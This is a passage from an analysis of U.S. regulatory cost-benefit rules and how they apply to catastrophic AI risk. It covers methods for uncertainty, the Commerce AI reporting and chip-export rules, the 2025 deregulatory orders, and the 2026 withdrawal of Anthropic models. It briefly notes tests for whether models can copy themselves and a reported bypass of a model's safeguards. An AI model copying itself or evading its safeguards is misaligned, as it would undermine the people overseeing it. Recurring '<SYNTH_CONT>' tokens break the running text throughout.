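The 2003 circular, like the 2023 version, told agencies to present several scenarios when they lacked probabilities. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, law professor Farber (2022) called this guidance vague because it did not explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber named runaway AI among the unprecedented dangers for which agencies needed more help.

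One method Farber recommended takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, called alpha, reflects how pessimistic the decision maker wants to be. In his example, two models of the same decision give expected harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, and nobody knows which model is right. Ignoring risk aversion, an alpha of 0.2 gives a combined harm of $2.8 billion (0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $1 billion), and an alpha of 0.8 gives $8.2 billion.

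Farber likes this method because it needs little data and makes the value judgment explicit to officials, who must decide which cases are plausible and how much weight to give the worst one. Its weakness is that no evidence can settle the value of alpha, so two administrators could read the same science and reach opposite decisions.

An agency would also have to average the expected harms under different models, as Farber does, rather than just the best and worst outcomes. Most safety rules make a disaster less likely without making it impossible. If the agency compared only outcomes, it would find the same disaster with or without the rule, plus compliance costs with it, and would always reject the rule.

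Farber also described robust decision making, a technique from the research organization RAND. Analysts run a computer model of a policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which the policy fails, and redesign it to work better in them. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The technique could help an agency choose between AI rules, but only once someone has a usable model of how AI accidents happen and how companies respond to regulation.

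Sunstein considered a stricter approach, called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when three conditions held together:

- The chooser cannot rely on any probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that are hard to accept.

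Economists object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection relies on probabilities that are missing. He is more concerned that avoiding the worst case is usually expensive. A society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes could spend everything it has on the first few and have nothing left for smaller but much more likely harms. Phillips-Robins adds that maximin gives no guidance when every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, as with pandemics.

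Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Officials following maximin would ban it, although the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain.

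He warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His argument supports relatively cheap safeguards, such as testing and security requirements, more strongly than it supports a ban. A safeguard at $300 million a year costs little compared with a possible trillion-dollar loss, while a ban could give up benefits as large as the harm it prevents.

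### Whether speculative benefits could justify any rule

The break-even table also shows how an agency could abuse the method. With an assumed loss of $600 trillion, a rule costing $300 million a year needs to reduce the yearly chance of that loss by only 1 in 2 million, and nobody could show that a rule would fail to do that. Almost any rule would pass if the assumed loss were large enough. Posner's own example was the particle accelerator. A few scientists thought it had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and if extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might have been a reason to ban accelerators.

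Phillips-Robins takes this objection seriously but argues against ignoring all tiny probabilities. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving far more. Repeating that trade eventually leads to a very small chance of a huge benefit, with no obvious place to stop. He notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. A fixed cutoff is simple, but it would exclude some dangers that are worth paying to reduce.

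His main reply is that when the claimed benefit is enormous and the evidence is weak, an agency should trust the estimate less and give more weight to what similar policies have achieved. In some statistical models, this adjustment is so strong that the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit rises. A claim that a policy could save ten lives may be believable, while a claim that it could save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. This advice is sound but hard to apply to the first rules on advanced AI, because they have few close precedents.

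Phillips-Robins would therefore also require agencies to justify a rule in words, without multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. This is a modest safeguard, since an agency can write a plausible justification for almost any rule. It would be stronger if the agency had to explain what companies would do differently under the rule and why that would make the harm less likely.

Another check is to apply the same standard to benefits and costs. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might cure terrible diseases or might destroy humanity. If an agency counts a remote chance that its rule prevents extinction, it should also count a remote chance that the rule delays such cures. The objection is therefore strongest against analyses that include speculative benefits but count only compliance as a cost.

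The standard formulas also work poorly for extreme losses. Phillips-Robins describes the economist Martin Weitzman's result that if very bad outcomes are likely enough and people are averse to risk, the expected loss can become infinite, implying that society should spend almost everything to avoid it. The certainty-equivalent formula in the 2023 circular has a similar problem with near-total losses. Analysts can cap the calculated loss by treating extinction as the worst possible outcome, but the result then depends on the value they assign to extinction. Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should use such figures to indicate direction, not as final answers.

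### Proposals for catastrophic risk and the final circular

Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to the 2003 circular that combined numerical analysis with this required qualitative argument. Because the circular covers only formal rules, he also drafted an executive order and general principles for agencies. Under the order, each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan listing the catastrophic risks in its field, expert estimates of their likelihood, and proposals for reducing them. He used "catastrophic" for risks that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

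The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, commented on OMB's draft in June 2023. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the draft's footnote on catastrophic risks but wanted OMB to go further. OMB adopted little of what they asked for:

- **Long-run effects:** They wanted to make the analysis of these effects mandatory, with a minimum period. OMB kept the footnote optional and set no minimum.
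- **Irreversible harm:** They wanted a discount rate of zero. OMB instead raised its proposed default rate, although an agency that built its own schedule could reach zero if it expected no growth in consumption.
- **Uncertainty:** They wanted more detailed advice on competing models and on the value of keeping options open. OMB encouraged agencies to consider the value of acting early but left them to work out how.

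Winter and colleagues also argued that any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk should count as a section 3(f)(1) rule and get a full analysis, citing the part of the test that covers material harm to public health or safety. That wording fits a rule that might increase a danger, but a rule meant to reduce one would more naturally qualify through the size of its benefits. For example, cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 2 in 10,000 is worth $200 million a year, the threshold in the 2023 order. An agency would have to estimate that benefit before it knew whether the rule required a full analysis.

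### How agencies analyzed AI rules through January 2025

Few AI rules came under the 2023 circular before Trump revoked it. The health department's HTI-1 rule, completed in early 2024, required makers of certified health-record software to give users information about predictive tools. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. Both came early enough that the 2003 circular still applied to them.

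Commerce proposed its reporting rule for advanced AI models after the change. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have covered anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. They would have had to report their plans to Commerce every quarter and then answer questions about security, safety tests and dangerous capabilities. The relevant tests included those of whether a model could copy itself, find software vulnerabilities or help someone make biological weapons.

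Commerce classified the proposal as a significant regulatory action but did not call it a section 3(f)(1) rule. It expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the reporting thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, but gave no dollar figure. It certified that the rule would not significantly affect many small businesses, so it did not have to analyze those effects separately. Commerce did not publish a full regulatory analysis, which the 2023 circular would have governed.

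In the Federal Register notice, Commerce described the benefits only in words. It wrote that the government needed the information to judge which models the defense industry could use safely, and to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons. It did not estimate how much the reports would reduce any danger.

Commerce could easily have added a rough break-even calculation. At $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours cost $1 million a year, so the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in a million. But reports don't prevent losses by themselves, so Commerce would also have had to explain how likely they were to reveal a danger that officials would otherwise miss, and what officials could do about it. That explanation would have been more informative than the break-even figure, which is low mainly because the rule costs little.

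A court would probably not have struck down the rule just because an estimate was missing. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulation justified partly by the data it would collect to help prevent future crises. The agency had described that benefit only in words, and the court held that the law did not require it "to measure the immeasurable". Courts may have become less forgiving since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but that decision did not require agencies to put a price on every benefit.

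In the last week of the Biden administration, Commerce issued a much broader AI rule, known as the AI diffusion rule. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the model weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for some buyers and destinations. The 2018 export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment. Commerce issued this one as an interim final rule that took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave most companies until May 15 to comply. The 2023 circular would have applied to any full regulatory analysis of the rule.

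The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the dangers qualitatively. Commerce cited government assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It also acknowledged that AI could improve access to health care, education and food around the world. A full analysis would have had to weigh the risks and the benefits, since restrictions that kept chips from an adversary could also delay useful AI elsewhere.

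The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the rule as "Other Significant", a category below section 3(f)(1), in the spring 2025 regulatory agenda. By then, Commerce had retitled the entry as a rescission, so the label may not reflect how the Biden administration classified the original rule. The label is surprising in either case, because license requirements on AI chips affect a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later.

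## The 2025 revocation and AI rules since

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The threshold for a section 3(f)(1) rule returned to $100 million a year, and a "novel" legal or policy issue was again enough to send a rule to OIRA.

The 2023 circular lasted about three weeks longer than Executive Order 14094. On January 31, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which required the OMB director to revoke the circular of November 9, 2023, and reinstate the one of September 17, 2003 (section 6(b), Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda.

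The 2023 circular had therefore applied to new proposals for 348 days. For final rules that it had not already covered as proposals, it took effect on January 1, 2025, as Xie recorded, and so applied for only 42 days. Trump froze pending rules on January 20, so an agency finishing such a rule had less than three weeks to use the new instructions.

Agencies went back to discount rates of 3 and 7 percent and to a general assumption of risk neutrality. They no longer had OMB's schedule of declining rates, its advice on certainty equivalents or its footnote on catastrophes. In April 2025, OMB also restored the older version of Circular A-94, its guide to analyzing federal spending programs. Its memoranda through June 24, 2026, include new discount rates for Circular A-94 but no new version of Circular A-4.

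### Ten repeals for each new rule and a cap on costs

Executive Order 14192 also set limits that were not in the 1993 order. An agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless a law prevents this. For fiscal year 2025, the combined cost of each agency's new and repealed rules had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the OMB director gives each agency a cost allowance, which can be positive or negative. An agency can exceed it only if a law requires the rule or the director approves in writing. Clark (2025), writing as OIRA's acting administrator, explained the system to agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*.

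In February 2025, Trump extended OIRA review to independent agencies through Executive Order 14215. An AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) now goes through the same review as one from the Commerce Department. Graham and Noe, two former OIRA officials, note in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (2026) that the change had long had bipartisan support.

Unlike a comparison of benefits and costs, a cost cap doesn't take a rule's benefits into account. Suppose an AI rule costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 1,000. Its expected benefit is $1 billion a year, so its net benefit is $700 million. If the agency's cost allowance is zero, the agency must still find $300 million in savings from at least ten repeals. It would need the same savings if the rule's benefit were zero or unknown.

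How much the public gains from the whole package depends on what the ten old rules were achieving. If they were obsolete, the public gains $1 billion a year. If they were providing $900 million in benefits, it gains $100 million. The new AI rule would then have to lower the chance of the loss by more than 9 in 10,000 for the package to produce a net benefit, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the rule alone. OMB would record no change in total cost in either case.

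The cap applies alongside the benefit test in the 1993 order, and together they make a rule with uncertain benefits harder to justify. If the cap allows an agency only one rule costing $300 million, the agency will find it easier to defend one that prevents a known number of injuries than one that reduces an unknown chance of disaster.

The cap does not cover regulations on national security, homeland security or foreign affairs, and OMB can exempt others. Commerce's 2024 proposal to make AI developers report their safety tests might have qualified for an exemption, since Commerce justified it on national defense grounds. A rule on AI in hiring or medical software probably would not qualify.

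Agencies easily met the target in the first year. According to *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, they completed 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory actions, a ratio of 129 to 1, and saved $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government publishes its binding rules. Many of the others dealt with guidance and policies. The *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* measures the present value of costs and cost savings, so lost benefits do not reduce the total.

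The five significant actions were also a small part of what agencies issued. Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree* (2026) describes an audit that compared OIRA's account with 2,334 final rules in the Federal Register. Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reports that the administration announced a plan in July 2026 covering 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion.

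### The administration's case and the missing benefits

The administration's economists defended this approach in *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*, a chapter of the 2026 *Economic Report of the President*. They argued that analyzing rules one at a time misses their combined burden on a company or a household, and that a limit on total costs makes agencies choose the rules that achieve the most per dollar and review old ones. They cited an estimate that the growth of federal regulation slowed the economy by 0.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2012.

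The point about combined burdens is a good one, because a company may be able to afford any one of 20 rules but not all of them. The economists' figures are less convincing. Agencies had put the lifetime cost of Biden-era rules at $1.8 trillion. The economists raised this to $5.02 trillion, using a study that found agencies often leave out large costs, but the economists made no similar correction for benefits that agencies leave out.

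They also estimated how much repealing the rules would increase growth. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the estimate assumes the rules "yield no market benefits", which they called "surely violated in practice". They added that it also leaves out productivity gains from deregulation, which would raise the estimate. Readers therefore cannot tell from these figures whether repealing the rules would leave people better off. On AI, the economists wrote that Biden's policies had threatened innovation, but they did not estimate what those policies cost or what harm they might have prevented.

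Critics say that agencies have made the same omission in individual repeals. On November 30, Farber (2026) wrote in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that Trump's agencies "seem blind to key benefits" of the rules they are rolling back. Earlier that month, in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, Farber (2026) called the Environmental Protection Agency's claimed savings "a house of cards". In *Bad Faith Disregard of Benefits and Science in Federal Environmental Deregulation*, the environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard (2026) complained that agencies often cite uncertainty about benefits as a reason to disregard them.

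These examples come from environmental rules, but the problem could be worse for AI. Researchers have studied the health effects of air pollution for decades. If uncertainty still justifies leaving out the benefits of cleaner air, an agency could leave out nearly every benefit of an AI safety rule. Farber, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, thought it "arbitrary and capricious" to respond to uncertainty by removing benefits. Courts use that standard to strike down poorly reasoned rules and repeals. A summary on OurEnergyPolicy lists the lost benefits of the original rule among the effects an agency must consider in a repeal.

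OMB has also given OIRA less time to catch such omissions. Memorandum M-25-36, dated October 21, 2025, gives OIRA 28 days to review most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules considered "facially unlawful", according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. The usual limit is 90 days. National Law Review reported that OMB also presented deregulation as a public benefit in itself, on the grounds that it increases liberty and market flexibility.

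Stuart Shapiro, a public policy dean at Rutgers University, went further in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, writing that the administration, in a memo on deregulation, had in effect told OIRA to "turn a blind eye" when good analysis showed that a repeal would be costly. He accepted that earlier presidents had sometimes overridden analyses they disliked, but thought they had at least felt bound to respect the method.

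### Health software and AI chips

The health department's HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 shows how lost benefits could matter for an AI rule. It would remove HTI-1's requirement to give users information about predictive tools in certified health-record software. The lost benefit is harder to estimate than the savings because it is the mistakes that doctors and hospitals would have avoided by knowing how a tool was built and tested.

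Break-even analysis can help here too. Suppose that removing the duty saves $20 million a year. With a statistical life valued at $13 million, the repeal would do more harm than good if the information prevented even two deaths a year nationwide. The information can prevent deaths only if hospitals use it, so before removing the duty, the department could first collect evidence on how often they do and whether they change their decisions as a result.

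Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, but it did not formally repeal it. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested this might be a stricter worldwide licensing system or a set of narrower controls on places where smuggling was a concern. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but GAO found that it had not been.

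A formal repeal would probably have gone to OIRA with an assessment of its costs and benefits. Commerce could stop enforcing the rule without such an assessment, so it did not have to weigh the gains to chip makers and foreign customers against any increase in the risk that adversaries would get advanced chips.

### The 2026 controls on AI models

The strongest federal controls on AI in 2026 also came from outside ordinary rulemaking. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models before release. Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully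 have required any of these without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

On June 12, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. Transformer criticized Commerce for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous to release.

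The legal basis was also uncertain. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay described this as a strained basis for restricting access to a model. It noted that Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but that the diffusion rule was supposed to create the category for model weights. The administration had thus abandoned a regulation that might have given it a clearer basis for acting, though GAO's finding leaves the category's status unclear.

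The voluntary framework is even harder to assess. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner wrote that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who can see it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

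Neither measure came with a public regulatory analysis, and the 1993 order probably did not require one. That order covers agency statements of general applicability that are meant to have the force of law, but Commerce's action targeted one company and the framework is officially voluntary. Executive Order 14192 defines regulation more broadly, to include guidance and decisions about a single party, but its national security exemption probably covers both measures. AI companies could therefore face large costs that agencies did not have to justify by their benefits or count toward the cap.

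There is a reasonable argument for acting this way in an emergency, because rulemaking takes an average of 18 months, according to the White House economists, and that is far too slow if a model already on the market turns out to be dangerous. But officials can make a rough estimate in a day. Suppose the 19-day withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million. It would break even if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion loss during those 19 days by 5 in 10,000, or about 1 percent over a full year. Officials might have believed the danger was that high, but publishing an estimate would have let others question it. Urgency is also a weaker excuse for the framework, which took about two months to write and stayed secret for months afterward.

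### Which Biden-era changes may last

Revesz defended his changes in a 2025 article, *The Evolution of Regulatory Review*. Graham and Noe replied in March 2026. John Graham ran OIRA under President George W. Bush and Paul Noe was his adviser, so they were partly judging changes to their own work, as they acknowledged. They agreed with Revesz that cost-benefit analysis favors neither more nor less regulation, and expected AI to be one of the subjects on which agencies would need OIRA's coordination. Their forecasts differed from one change to another:

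| Biden-era change | Graham and Noe's forecast |
|---|---|
| Online meetings between OIRA and the public | Likely to continue |
| Removing the "novel" issues test | Not expected to return |
| Raising the threshold for a full analysis | Possible, preferably after more study |
| A single 2 percent discount rate | Several rates, though not necessarily 3 and 7 percent |
| Lower rates for distant effects | Likely to become more common |
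| Global benefits of climate rules | Separate national and global figures |

The disagreement over the threshold is about whether more analysis is worth its cost. Graham and Noe responded to Revesz's argument about staff time by saying he had not shown that analyses of rules between $100 million and $200 million cost more than they were worth. They suspected that agencies do too little analysis and often do it badly, and cited a 1987 Environmental Protection Agency study that found returns of more than a thousand times the cost. That study covered the agency's own analyses, including those of very large rules, so it is weak evidence about rules near the threshold. Graham and Noe also thought AI might make analysis cheaper, which would weaken the case for doing less of it.

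Graham and Noe were firmer about the "novel" issues test. Revesz had given the Administrator the decision on whether a rule met it, but they saw no evidence that career staff had misused the test and could not remember ever disagreeing with the staff's judgment. Their position is better for AI rules, because a low-cost rule can raise issues that no agency has faced before. Staff who stay from one administration to the next can notice such a rule even if the President has no interest in it.

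Most of OMB's reviewers agree with Graham and Noe on discount rates. Graham and Noe also cited a letter in which former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed using a single rate. In a 2024 working paper, Nesje and colleagues supported a single rate, arguing that several results confuse officials.

Courts may do more than any circular to keep cost-benefit analysis in use. Graham and Noe argue that agencies have needed it more since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on deference. They cite a 2026 decision by a federal court in Texas that struck down an FTC rule requiring companies to provide more information before a merger. The court found that the FTC had not shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. An AI reporting rule would also impose costs to collect information whose value is uncertain, and a court that reasoned the same way might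 not accept a description of the rule's benefits without numbers.

Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to overturn such a rule even if good analysis shows that its benefits exceed its costs, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar one without a new law. Graham and Noe counted 22 resolutions under the act that Trump had signed in his second term by February 4, 2026.
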